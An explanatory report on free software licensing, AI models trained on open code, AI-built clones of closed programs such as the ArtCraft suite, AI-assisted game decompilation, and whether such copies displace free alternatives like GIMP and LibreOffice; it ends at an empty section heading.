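# Free software code in AI training, and whether AI-made copies of closed software harm free alternatives

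## Free software licences and the four ways AI can copy a program

Free software is software whose licence lets anyone run, study, change and share it. Most people use "free software" and "open-source software" interchangeably. Some free software is a free alternative to closed software, whose makers withhold the code or forbid others to change and share it. GIMP and Krita, for example, can do much of what Adobe Photoshop does, and LibreOffice can do much of what Microsoft Office does. Volunteers write a good part of these programs, and the projects depend on donations, sponsorship and the occasional user who becomes a contributor.

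AI models that write code learned largely from free software, because anyone can download it. People now use these models to bring closed programs to new platforms, to imitate them, to rewrite free programs under other licences and to build commercial products from scratch. One worry is displacement, in which a free project loses users, contributors or income to a substitute. Another is that model makers and their customers break the terms on which programmers shared their code. The two need separate answers because whether a copy is lawful does not determine whether it displaces a free project.

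### Source code and permission

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A compiler usually turns it into object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Most closed software ships only in compiled form. A determined outsider can try decompilation, which reconstructs readable code from the compiled program, but most of the original names and comments are lost. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free licence, defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". SPDX's *GNU Lesser General Public License v3.0 only*, an entry in a public catalogue of licences, reproduces that text. Decompiled code is unlikely to meet this definition.

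Copyright arises the moment someone writes a program. The advocacy group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) explains in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) that sharing software is therefore illegal by default, and that a licence is the copyright holder's permission to share it. Code on a public website with no licence is not free software, because its author keeps every right. If nobody owns the copyright in a program, nobody can attach licence terms to it, and FSFE expects this will usually be true of code written wholly by a model.

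People can run a GPL program without accepting the licence. But only the licence gives anyone other than the copyright holder the right to change or distribute the program, so doing either outside its terms infringes copyright. Courts have backed this reasoning. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a US court treated the breach of a free licence on model-railway software as copyright infringement. The paper also describes lawsuits by the developers of BusyBox, a GPL program that several companies had shipped inside products without source code. In many of those suits, the companies agreed to release the source code.

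Because the GPL relies on copyright, it imposes no duty where copyright law requires no permission. Version 3 defines modifying a work as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", and it expressly preserves fair use. Much of the legal argument about AI and free code is therefore about copyright, and only secondarily about the wording of licences.

### What each licence requires

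Permissive licences require little beyond keeping notices. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a derivative work, meaning a new work based on the protected expression of an earlier one, to use the same licence and supply the source code. SPDX's *MIT License* has three short paragraphs, while SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* and the Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (AGPL) have many sections.

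| Licence | Main duties | Trigger | Use in a closed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright and permission notice | Copying the program or a substantial portion | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | Pass on the licence and notices; mark changed files | Distributing the work or a derivative | Yes |
| LGPL v3 | Keep the library and changes to it under the LGPL or GPL, with source; let users substitute a modified library | Distributing the library, or a program combined with it | Yes, on those conditions |
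| GPL v3 | Put the whole derivative under the GPL, with source | Distributing copies | Only if nobody outside receives a copy |
| AGPL v3 | As for the GPL, plus an offer of source to remote users | Distributing copies, or letting people use a modified version over a network | Only if nobody outside receives a copy or uses it remotely |

Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence from every contributor, which ends for anyone who brings a patent suit over the work. The LGPL is meant mainly for libraries, ready-made code that other programs call. A closed application may use an LGPL library if the application's maker lets users replace the library with their own version and reverse-engineer the combined program to debug their changes.

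The GPL family comes from the GNU Project, which Richard Stallman founded in 1983, and the Free Software Foundation, which supports it. The GPL requires a company to share source code only when it gives others a copy of the program. According to the GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL*, a company may alter a GPL program and use it internally for as long as it likes without publishing anything. It may also run its altered version on a public web server, because visitors receive no copy. The AGPL requires anyone who runs a modified version on a public server to offer users its source code, but adds no duty for those who run an unmodified copy. The GPL's exemption for web servers matters for AI services because their customers also get answers over a network without receiving a copy of the software.

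The GNU Project also gives a reason for choosing copyleft that is directly relevant to displacement. An author who uses the GPL need not "compete with a proprietary modified version of your own work". This is reciprocity, the expectation that those who build on shared code share their own work on the same terms. The protection has always been limited to rivals who modify the author's program and does not cover those who write their own.

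People didn't reliably keep to the terms before AI either. Jahanshahi and colleagues used World of Code, an archive that approximates all open-source software, to trace files that developers had copied directly from one project to another. They found a potential licence conflict in 39.4% of the project pairs, often because a licence was unclear or missing. No court has looked at these possible breaches. An analysis of the dependencies that projects declare would have detected only 2.43% of the copying, so most authors would have had no easy way of noticing it.

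### Expression, function and the clean room

Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Computer Programs* lists algorithms, functions, logic and system design as unprotected, and the shorter notice in the Office's *Computer Programs* adds ideas, methods and layouts. Anyone may therefore write another photo editor with layers and the same blending arithmetic. Screen displays are a partial exception, because a program's registration can cover screens that contain enough creative expression. A clone that copies a rival's artwork therefore carries some risk even if all its code is new.

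Someone who has studied the original code may reproduce its expression without meaning to. The clean-room method is meant to prevent this, and Compaq's copy of the IBM BIOS is the standard example. In 1982 Compaq wanted to sell a computer that would run software made for the IBM PC. IBM had built the PC largely from parts that anyone could buy, but it held the copyright in the BIOS, the small built-in program that starts the machine and passes requests from software to hardware. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual. Compaq split its engineers into two groups. One group read IBM's code and wrote down what each routine had to do. The other group wrote a new BIOS from that description, which behaved like IBM's, and they could not have copied IBM's wording because they had never seen it.

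Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's newer computers, is still influenced by this method. Its *Copyright policy* treats the clean room as a strong defence, but notes that the law does not require it and that it guarantees nothing. The project considers the textbook version too burdensome for most volunteers and aims for an equivalent result. Except for a few trusted people, contributors who disassemble Apple's software may only write documentation for that area, and others then write the code. The policy forbids translating decompiled code directly. The project had often seen other people publish such translations as "open source".

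### How code models and coding agents work

A code model is a neural network, in practice a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a stretch of code, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can continue code that was not in its training data. It can also reproduce some passages closely or word for word, especially ones that recur often in the data, which researchers call memorisation. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding answers that pass tests or that people prefer.

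The finished model contains no source files, and its answers normally don't say where the code came from. Stallman (2014), in *www/licenses gpl-faq.html*, advised programmers to put a licence notice in every source file, because a file can be separated from its licence when someone copies it into another project. A model can separate code from its licence even when every file in the training data carries a notice. Jahanshahi and colleagues also point out that a significant portion of the code in training sets has no licence at all.

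A coding agent is a model joined to software that can open files and run commands. The user sets a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as editing a file. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which uses it to propose the next one. Tests guide this loop. Each test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. When a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. The loop can run for hours without a person reading the code.

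Tests describe what a program does, so an agent with a good set of them, or with a running copy of the original to compare against, can work towards the same behaviour much as Compaq's second group did. Compaq could vouch that this group had never read IBM's code, but someone who uses a model trained on most public code can rarely vouch that it was not trained on the original program's code.

### Four cases

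People speak of AI "copying software" when they mean quite different acts:

1. A closed program ported to a free platform. Someone moves a Windows-only photo editor to Linux, for instance, with a model doing the conversion. Without the vendor's source code, the work often has to start from decompilation. The vendor's rights are at stake, and the free alternative gets a rival on its home ground.
2. A closed program cloned. A developer has a model write a separate program with the same features and a similar interface, then releases it under a free or a closed licence. A free clone adds to the stock of free software and may still draw users from an older free project.
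3. A free program rewritten under another licence. A model produces new code to replace GPL or LGPL code, and the publisher issues it on permissive or closed terms, as in the dispute over chardet, a Python library. Here the rights at stake belong to free software authors.
4. A new closed product written by a model trained on free code. No particular program serves as the original. A complaint has to rest on the training itself, or on passages that the model reproduced.

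An argument that works for one kind of copying often fails for another. For example, the freedom to imitate a program's functions helps someone who clones it, but does little for someone who ports it by translating its decompiled code.

### One function and its licence

Suppose a free file manager contains this Python function, which shortens long file names for display:

```python
# Copyright (C) 2019 A. Author
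# Licence: GNU GPL, version 3 or later
def shorten(name, width):
    if len(name) <= width:
        return name
    tail = name[-7:]
    head = name[:width - len(tail) - 1]
    return head + "…" + tail
```

With a width of 16, "annual-report-final.odt" becomes "annual-r…nal.odt". At widths from one to seven, the function mistakenly returns a string longer than the original name. A real function this short might contain too little original expression for copyright to protect, so this example stands in for a longer one.

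If a company copies the function into its own program and distributes the result, the GPL applies to the whole program, and the company infringes copyright if it keeps the source code closed. The GPL requires nothing if the program never leaves the company.

Translation is nearly as clear. When someone on a mailing list asked about rewriting a small GPL game from C in another language, one reply in *licence and authorship question* (2018) held that a rewrite in a completely different language is not copying and would belong to whoever wrote it. Stallman (2018) disagreed in the same thread. He said that translation, by hand or by machine, is a kind of modification, so the translated program must stay under the GPL. US copyright law also lists translations among derivative works. A line-by-line JavaScript version of `shorten` would therefore keep both its licence and its flaw. The same should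 hold when someone pastes the function into a model and asks for JavaScript, since the GNU Project holds that a program's translated output inherits the copyright status of its input. People can still dispute how loose a translation must be before it counts as a new program.

If a programmer who has never seen the function receives only its tests, a list of names, widths and expected results, whatever that person writes is new work and the GPL does not apply to it. Stallman agrees that a program written from scratch to do the same job is not a modification of the original. This may hold even if the programmer has read the original. Cowan (2001), in *Does "modification" include translation to another HLL?*, argued that a programmer who reads a Fortran program and then invents a Perl program for the same purpose has not made a derivative work, and that the two may share code where there is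 only one straightforward way to write it. If the test files carry the GPL, however, copying them into the new project is ordinary copying. The outcome is settled for a human programmer, but if an agent does the work, it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in the result and whether the model's training data already included `shorten`.

In the last route, the model was trained on the original function. A user asks for a function that shortens file names and never mentions the file manager. If the answer matches the original nearly word for word, and the original has enough expression to protect, few lawyers would deny that the output contains protected text, but they disagree about who is responsible for it. If the answer does the same job in different words, it is disputed whether the training matters at all. It is also disputed whether the model's developer needed permission to train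 on the function in the first place, and courts have begun to rule on that question. A version that failed at the same narrow widths as the original would hint at memorisation, though a programmer working independently could easily make the same mistake.

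## What AI has copied from closed software so far

On 3 October 2026 the software engineer Brandon Thomas announced free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere Pro. He had built them with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5, and their public code history went back only three days. The suite, which most people call ArtCraft after Thomas's company, is the best-documented attempt so far to clone closed desktop software with AI. Most other examples are games, and the people who copy those start from the compiled program, which Thomas says he did not do.

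### The ArtCraft suite

Thomas has worked in software for 15 years, about ten of them with the programming language Rust, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. He cites Adobe's cancellation fees as one reason for the project. His company also sells access to AI image and video models, and he says these sales will help pay for the free programs. ArtCraft offers optional subscriptions that include credit for AI models, according to Harper (2026) in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*.

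According to ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps*, all the code is on GitHub under permissive licences, so anyone may build a closed product on it. The programs run on Linux, Windows and macOS. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) reported that by mid-October the company had added counterparts to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, along with an audio program and a computer-aided design (CAD) program. ArtCraft therefore overlaps with LibreOffice as well as GIMP and Krita.

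AI agents did most of the programming, at least for the video editor FilmCraft. According to PyTorchKR's *Crafting Apps* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the project's public files as of 7 October, the agents consulted a person only about licences outside an approved list, spending money, publishing, privacy, destructive changes to the code history, and anything the written rules left open. In all seven programs, each menu item and tool is also a command that an agent can call without moving a mouse, which should make it easier for an agent to test its own work.

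Thomas announced on the forum site Reddit that "We're going to reach 100% parity within a month". Parity here means doing everything the Adobe original does, in the same way. He was soon more cautious on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where he said that the programs were nowhere close to ready and that 99% parity would take months rather than years.

According to the project's own files, on 7 October PhotoCraft, the Photoshop clone, had 60 to 70% of Photoshop's features but was only 25 to 35% of the way to being usable for daily professional work. By mid-October, the second figure was about 45%. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) cites the same 45% and a roadmap estimate of 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours to full parity. One agent working around the clock would need about three to six months. Twenty agents could finish in five to nine days if the work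 divided perfectly among them, but large programming jobs rarely divide that way.

These numbers all come from the project itself, and some of the early ones look too optimistic. For example, the roadmap for DesignCraft, the page-layout program, listed about 170 hours of remaining work for a single agent, but reviewers found that the program failed at its main job.

### What worked and what failed

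Several people published tests within two weeks of the release. Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) reports running the Linux versions on 8 October and editing a picture within a couple of minutes. Downes (2026), in a short comment on TechSpot's story *Software is over*, described trying the photo organiser LightCraft the same day. Popular AI tested the suite more broadly. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* found the programs simple to install and tiny, at up to about 50 megabytes each, but concluded that they could not yet replace Photoshop or Premiere. In the most recent test, *Testing LightCraft*, Brennan (2026), an experienced Lightroom user, tried the program on a Mac at the end of November.

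| ArtCraft program | Adobe original | What testers reported |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | Popular AI managed basic and moderate edits; complex files in Photoshop's PSD format were the main weakness |
| LightCraft | Lightroom | Downes could not import raw files from a Nikon camera; Brennan imported Sony raw files after an update, then edited and exported photos |
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | Popular AI found it capable of ordinary drawing jobs where open file formats are acceptable |
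| FilmCraft | Premiere Pro | Creative Bloq judged the suite not ready to replace Premiere |
| EffectCraft | After Effects | Popular AI found many familiar commands, but core professional work broke down |
| DesignCraft | InDesign | Popular AI had the same result as with EffectCraft; Tedium saw no fonts until an update and could not enter colours by code |
| PrintCraft, later PdfCraft | Acrobat Pro | Popular AI completed everyday PDF tasks |

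Raw files hold the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor, and serious photographers work from them. When LightCraft failed to read the Nikon files, it offered the JPEG copies instead, which Downes did not consider a real substitute. By late November Brennan could adjust exposure and colour, copy the settings from one photo to others and export the results quickly. The arrow keys did not move the sliders, and LightCraft could not show a photo's exposure settings over the image, as Lightroom can. Brennan called it a promising competitor, but Thomas's month had run out some weeks earlier and LightCraft still did not do everything Lightroom does.

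PhotoCraft impressed people who knew Photoshop. McHenry's Lair's *ArtCraft Review* (2026), written by someone who had used Photoshop for nearly 30 years, found the clone familiar, though closer to the Photoshop of 2020 than to the current one. The review was a first impression of version 0.7.0, and version 0.8.2 was out a day later. Early reviews of ArtCraft, good or bad, are therefore a poor guide to its present state.

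The fastest releases may carry the most risk. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* reports commenters' doubts that the downloads were safe or worked well. The test reports don't settle whether the downloads are safe, because a program can edit photos well and still mishandle a malicious file.

According to ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft*, 134 of 135 real-world PSD files "round-trip byte for byte". This means that if someone opens such a file in PhotoCraft and saves it again, the new file is identical to the old one, so saving alone does not damage a client's file. But a program can pass this test by copying the parts it does not understand. It may still draw those parts wrongly, or spoil them once the user changes something. Popular AI repeatedly found similar gaps, where a command existed but behaved differently, or an export finished and then failed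 in the next program.

The testers mostly compared ArtCraft with Adobe's programs. Whether current GIMP or Krita users would prefer PhotoCraft matters more for free projects, but the reviews include little about that.

### What the model had to work from

Press accounts differ on what Claude was working from. Thomas presents ArtCraft as a clean-room project and, according to Creative Bloq, says that nothing in it copies copyrighted material. The files that PyTorchKR summarised contain a matching rule that contributors, human or AI, may use public specifications and watch the Adobe programs run, but may not look inside them.

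TechSpot's news story, by contrast, describes the method as "AI-powered reverse engineering". This is compatible with the clean-room account, since "reverse engineering" can also mean studying a program from the outside. The summary of a second TechSpot article, *Decompilation on Steroids*, is harder to reconcile with that account because it lists Photoshop with the games GoldenEye and Halo as software that is "being decompiled". If that were accurate, someone would have given Adobe's compiled code to a model. But the article itself calls the ArtCraft programs clones, so the summary may be loosely worded.

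Only the clean-room account has supporting documents. They record the instructions, but an outsider cannot tell from them what the agents opened. Some of the shared rules are in a repository that the project keeps private. ArtCraft has a written clean-room policy, and there is no public evidence that anyone broke it.

If the agents followed the policy, they were in one way more careful than Compaq, whose first group of engineers read IBM's code before describing it, because nobody working on ArtCraft was supposed to read Adobe's code. But the policy is about Adobe, and it does not undo whatever Claude learned in training, which may well have included the public source code of GIMP and Krita. FilmCraft's list of approved licences can only help with outside code that an agent knowingly brings in. So although ArtCraft is a clone of closed programs, it also raises free software authors' complaint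 about training.

### Why decompiling a game suits an agent

Many of the game projects use matching decompilation. The aim is to write source code that produces exactly the same bytes as the released game when built with the original compiler and settings. Volunteers did this by hand for years, often spending hours on one function.

Typically, a tool such as Ghidra, a free program for analysing compiled code, turns one function of the game into a rough draft in C. A programmer tidies the draft and compiles it, and another tool compares the result with the original. A new version of a function that adds up a player's ammunition may give the right total every time and still not match, because the compiler has put two instructions in the opposite order. The programmer then swaps two lines or changes the type of a variable, and compiles again. The function is finished when every byte matches.

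This loop suits an agent because the comparison gives a definite pass or fail and shows where any differences are, so nobody has to judge whether the code is good. A match proves that the new source and the original produce the same program, but not that the two sources are similar.

*Decompilation on Steroids* reports that projects for GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo: Combat Evolved all passed major milestones in the autumn of 2026. TechSpot credits AI with only part of this progress. Many of the projects that made headlines built on five or six years of volunteer work, and AI agents mainly helped with the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. Better tools also contributed. In a stronger demonstration of what AI can do, a developer ran 17 agents together and rebuilt a playable Call of Duty game from 2009 out of its compiled program, although being playable is a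 looser standard than matching the original byte for byte.

A decompiled game is a reconstruction of the closed program, and people often use it to bring the game to a new platform. Decompilation projects therefore belong with ports, even when nobody has released a port yet. Decompilation is also the opposite of clean-room development, because it depends on studying the original code. That matters for whether these projects infringe copyright, which a later section discusses.

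### Why an application clone has no answer key

Nobody can check PhotoCraft this way, because a program newly written in Rust will not compile to the same bytes as Photoshop and isn't supposed to. ArtCraft's agents have to rely on weaker checks. For example, they could apply the same blur to the same picture in both programs and compare the pixels. The clean-room rule would allow this comparison because it only requires watching Photoshop run.

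Checks like this work well for a single filter. But Photoshop has many commands, and people combine them in ways that no list of tests will cover. Some of what professionals value is also hard to test. An agent comparing finished strokes would pass the brush in Popular AI's example, which draws correctly but feels terrible in long use.

This helps explain why PhotoCraft's feature count was so far ahead of its readiness for real work. An agent can confirm that a menu item exists and does something sensible, but usually only a working designer will notice that the result is subtly wrong. Other defects were simpler. The missing box for colour codes in DesignCraft was easy to see and should be easy to fix, and an ordinary update gave LightCraft working Sony imports. Thomas has asked users to report bugs, and their reports can gradually provide the checks that the agents lack. How quickly that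 happens depends on how many people put up with an unfinished program, a familiar problem for volunteer projects too.

### Reverse-engineering scores

Games owe some of their progress to the answer key, but models have also become much better at reading compiled code in general. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, gives results that OpenAI reported on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges based on compiled programs:

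| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

The programs in SRE-Bench were private, so the models are unlikely to have recognised source code from their training data. GPT-6 Astra solved more than 99% of the challenges within four attempts, so the benchmark can hardly measure further progress.

Ordinary users are unlikely to get the same results. The best scores took a lot of computing, and OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards that limit some kinds of reverse engineering in its public products. A benchmark challenge is also a much smaller job than rebuilding a commercial application. Large programs are still harder to rebuild, as are those whose makers scramble the code or run part of it on their own servers.

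A compiled application can contain hundreds of thousands of functions, far more than a model can take in at once, so an agent uses Ghidra or a similar tool to read one function at a time and see which other functions call it. The agent may then guess what the function does, such as loading a saved file, and run the program to check. If the result supports the guess, the agent replaces the function's meaningless label with a descriptive name, which the tool stores. Over days, the tool's database becomes a partly labelled map of the program that the agent can consult without having to remember earlier steps.

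An engineer with such a map can write a compatible program, repair an old one or port it. The first group in a clean room could use the same map. Most of the examples published so far involve games. Popular AI describes users who removed old restrictions from games, repaired modifications that a vendor's update had broken, and got old titles running on modern systems. Games are convenient because the user can make a change, start the game and see at once whether it worked.

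### Few documented ports to Linux

Documented AI-assisted ports of closed desktop applications are scarce, whether by vendors or outsiders, even though many people would like Adobe's programs on Linux. McHenry's Lair, for example, names Photoshop as one of the few programs that still tie its author to Windows. Harper reports a drastic increase in unofficial ports and reverse engineering, but describes a trend that began with games and then extended to ArtCraft, whose Linux versions are new programs rather than ports.

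Some of the game ports don't depend much on AI either. Static recompilers, such as N64Recomp for the Nintendo 64, mechanically translate a game's machine code into source code that compiles on a modern computer. Nobody needs to understand the game's code for this step. TechSpot credits such tools with opening up a whole console's library at a time.

One likely reason applications lag behind games is that an old game no longer changes, so a finished port stays correct. Adobe updates Photoshop regularly, and a port made from last year's compiled version would fall behind with each release unless someone repeated much of the work. A clone avoids this problem because its developers can choose which features to follow. They also don't translate the vendor's code, which avoids the most obvious legal danger. For someone who wants to leave Windows, a good clone may work just as well as a port.

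Free software is easier to copy than any of these programs because its source code is already public. An agent that rewrites a free program needs no decompiler and can often use the project's own tests. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* describes Malus.sh, a website that rewrites free programs for a small fee. The new version does the same job without the original licence. The service works, although its creators meant it as satire.

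## The case that free alternatives lose

Malus.sh began as satire, but services like it worry free software authors for two reasons. A customer benefits from the authors' work without accepting their terms, which seems unfair. The authors' projects may also end up with fewer users and helpers. Either complaint can be right when the other is wrong, though people often treat them as one. Suppose a company trains a model on Krita's source code and nobody stops using Krita. Contributors can still call this unfair, although the project has lost nothing. Suppose instead that a company trains a model only on code it has paid for, and the model writes a painting program that takes half of Krita's users. The company has not wronged Krita's contributors, but the project is still harmed.

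### Why contributors call it unfair

In *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*, the security specialist Wisniewski (2026) describes a balance that took 40 years to reach. Authors shared their code, so beginners could learn from it and companies could build the internet on it. In return, copyright let authors set conditions that courts would enforce. Model makers then took whatever they found online, regardless of its licence. Wisniewski sees no willingness to make them comply and concludes that "the social contract has been broken".

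An author's loss depends on the licence. Someone who chose the MIT licence loses credit, because a model's answer normally comes without the copyright notice. Someone who chose the GPL also loses access to a company's improvements if the company uses a model to produce a similar program and keeps the source closed.

The fairness argument doesn't depend on whether any of this breaks a licence, which a later section covers. The programmer Hong made this point after the maintainer of chardet replaced its LGPL code with an MIT-licensed version written by Claude. Two well-known programmers, Salvatore Sanfilippo and Armin Ronacher, had defended the reimplementation of libraries, and Hong replied, "Their legal reasoning might be correct. That's not the point." Hong's essay *Is legal the same as legitimate* (2026) argues that an act can be legal without being legitimate. Corbet's *The relicensing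 of chardet* (2026) reports that the wider discussion also centred on whether rewriting code with a model is a legitimate way to remove copyleft.

The free software movement itself began with a rewrite, which is a difficulty for the fairness argument. The GNU Project set out to replace Unix, a closed operating system, with compatible free programs. A defender of the argument can answer that GNU gave users rights they didn't have with Unix, while a closed rewrite of a GPL program gives users fewer rights than the original did. An MIT-licensed rewrite is in between, because its users keep their rights but the next company to distribute the code may make its version closed.

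The complaint is strongest when someone rewrites a free program, because its authors can say that the rewrite drops their license terms. In the other three cases, free software authors can usually object only that their code helped to train the model.

### From training to a weaker project

The argument about consequences is a chain of six steps, each with its own assumption:

1. Companies train models on free code. The argument assumes that the models would be much worse at programming without it.
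2. The models make copying cheap. "Cheap" has to cover testing and years of updates as well as the first version.
3. Someone releases a substitute. It must be good enough for the jobs that people do with the free program.
4. The free program loses users. This assumes that the substitute's users would otherwise have chosen the free program, and not a closed one.
5. The project loses contributors. Some of the people who leave, or who never arrive, must be people who would have helped.
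6. The project weakens. This assumes that the remaining contributors can't make up the difference, even with AI tools of their own.

An invented example shows how much the fourth and fifth steps matter. A closed photo editor comes to Linux and gains 100,000 users. Of these, 70,000 would otherwise have kept a Windows computer to run the same editor, so the free program loses only the other 30,000. If one user in 10,000 contributes code, the project loses three contributors, which would severely damage a project with five contributors but barely affect one with 300.

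The first step matters less than it seems. It strengthens the fairness argument, but users would leave Krita for a good enough rival no matter what its maker had used for training. A ban on training with free code would protect Krita's users and contributors only if it made the models worse at copying.

The chain works differently in each of the four cases. When a closed program is ported to a free platform, the second step is the weak one, because the port has to keep up with the vendor's updates. If someone managed that, the third step would be easy, because a ported Photoshop would open the same files and have the same commands as the original. People who use GIMP only because Photoshop doesn't run on Linux would probably be the first to leave. It is hard to guess how many contributors would go with them, because some of these people may never have cared about GIMP, but frustrated users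 are also the ones with a reason to fix it.

The first version of a clone can be built quickly, as ArtCraft was, but its quality is in doubt. Training may also help more directly here, since the public code of GIMP and Krita includes working examples of layers, brushes and file formats. If the clone costs nothing, GIMP can no longer win people over on price. But if the clone is itself free software, it may attract the contributors GIMP loses. GIMP would then be weaker, but free software as a whole might be no worse off.

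When someone uses an AI agent to rewrite a free program, the agent can read the original's source code, so what the model remembers from training hardly matters. The rewrite can also be such a close substitute that other programs can call it without any changes. The users the free program could lose are mostly programmers and companies. The fifth step has an extra cause here, because a company that ships its own rewrite of a GPL program no longer has to publish its changes.

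farnz (2026), in *Is it free software?*, a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, gives OpenWrt as an example. OpenWrt is a free operating system for home routers. It grew out of source code that the manufacturer Linksys published because its routers ran Linux, which is under the GPL. farnz argues that if a company could have had a model write an entire router system, it would have had no need to copy Linux, and OpenWrt would never have existed. In this account, the model doesn't need to be legally in the clear. Proving that it copied only has to cost more than a free project can afford. Small changes that the model makes along the way even help the company, because they make copying harder to prove. farnz expects large copyright holders to be able to strike deals with AI companies, leaving free projects to find and sue infringers themselves.

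Another commenter in the thread, kleptog, was not convinced, and asked which free programs people want to copy but don't feel able to simply take. Kleptog argued that code is mostly functional, that most problems have only a few good solutions, and that reusing an algorithm from Linux was never infringement. In kleptog's view, the GPL matters because it stops companies from taking the kernel as a whole. But OpenWrt seems to be the kind of program kleptog asked about, since a router maker wants a whole operating system. The better objection to farnz is that an agent that can replace a small library can't necessarily replace Linux, which supports thousands of devices.

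A new closed product written by a model displaces a free program only if it does the same job. But a free program can also lose possible users when nobody has released a rival. Someone who needs to shrink 200 pictures can now ask a model for a short script instead of installing GIMP. Such losses could be widespread, though they are hard to trace to any one product.

Wisniewski also describes a more direct way for a project to weaken. Its authors may stop sharing their code, even if nobody releases a substitute. AI makes it easier to find security holes in public code, and people send projects large numbers of poor AI-written changes that volunteers have to sort through. "I now have every incentive to not share my work," Wisniewski writes. These problems would do the most harm where people share for credit or in the hope of improvements. They should matter less to someone who publishes a tool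 mainly because they need it themselves.

### Stallman on closed programs for free systems

The argument that fewer users lead to fewer contributors predates AI. In *The Free Software Community After 20 Years*, Stallman (2004) called a closed driver or database released for GNU/Linux "an attractive nuisance", though many users would thank the company that released it. GNU/Linux is the free operating system that combines GNU programs with the Linux kernel.

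He reasoned that people commonly write a free program either because no program does the job or because they want to be free of the closed one that does. Once they accept the closed program, only the second motive is left to produce a free replacement, and the work may take years.

Stallman added that people can help a free replacement just by using it before it is finished, because this encourages its developers to continue. That makes the chain more plausible, because if encouragement from users matters, a project can suffer when it loses people who would never have written code.

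In 2004 Stallman found it hard to dispute that closed programs make GNU/Linux more popular. He went further when Valve, a games company, announced that it would bring its closed games to the system. In *Nonfree DRM'd Games on GNU/Linux*, he wrote that the games might tempt existing users to install closed software but might also persuade players to give up Windows, and he guessed that the direct good would outweigh the direct harm. He still worried about indirect harm, because a version of the system that comes with software for these games "will teach users that the point is not freedom".

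An AI-made port of Photoshop would fit this argument almost exactly. It would let some people leave Windows, but fewer people on Linux would then need GIMP to improve. Someone who wants more people on Linux could reasonably welcome the port, but anyone who wants a free photo editor as good as Photoshop has cause to worry. ArtCraft is different because its permissive licence makes it free software. By Stallman's standard, a free clone that does the job is a success, even if GIMP loses users to it. But the licence also lets companies make closed versions, and his objection would apply again if people moved to one.

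### When rewriting costs less than complying

Stallman's argument is about what volunteers want, while Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, makes an economic argument about companies. Copyleft makes them choose between sharing their source code and doing without the free program. In Hatta's account, companies often complied because writing their own version would have cost more. The examples are the GNU compiler collection, the Linux kernel and readline, a library that lets people edit the commands they type. Skilled engineers would once have needed years to replace any of them.

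The argument can be written as a rule. A company rewrites a copyleft program when

R + pL < C

Here R is the cost of rewriting, including tests and upkeep. The company loses a copyright case with probability p and would then lose L, so its expected legal loss is pL. C is the cost of compliance, mainly the profit the company would give up by publishing its own source code.

The table applies the rule to three imaginary programs. All the figures are invented and based on the assumption that agents cut the cost of rewriting to a tenth.

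| Program | R before agents | R with agents | pL | C | Choice before | Choice with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small library | $60,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Comply | Rewrite |
| Medium-sized program | $600,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | Comply | Rewrite |
| Very large system | $50 million | $5 million | $500,000 | $2 million | Comply | Comply |

Before agents, rewriting the medium-sized program would have cost the company $700,000, compared with $250,000 for complying. With agents, rewriting costs $160,000, so the company rewrites. The very large system stays protected until rewriting it costs less than $1.5 million. Hatta expects copyleft to fail in this order, library by library, with "no headline moment", and says small utility libraries are "already well within the cost-effective evasion range".

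Free projects can't do much about R, but a credible threat to sue would raise pL. In the example, the company faces a 10% chance of losing $1 million, and it would comply again if that chance rose above 19%. Hatta doubts that this will happen often, because most maintainers can't afford to sue a large vendor. But Hatta doesn't claim that AI rewrites already succeed in removing copyleft, and accepts that a rewrite could infringe even if it shares no passages with the original.

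Rewriting also adds upkeep. A company that keeps the free program gets other people's fixes for nothing, but one that rewrites it has to maintain its own version. In the medium-sized example, an extra $30,000 a year in upkeep would use up the saving in three years. The rule also leaves out a third choice. Companies that could find a permissively licensed program to do the same job never had to weigh compliance against rewriting.

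The rule also has little bearing on people who use GIMP, Krita or LibreOffice. Someone who only runs a GPL program has no source code to publish, so C is zero and they have no reason to rewrite it. The rule matters for companies that build free code into products they distribute. Substitutes are the main threat to desktop programs, so the cost of copying Photoshop matters more for them than the cost of rewriting GPL code to avoid its license.

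### What two large rewrites cost

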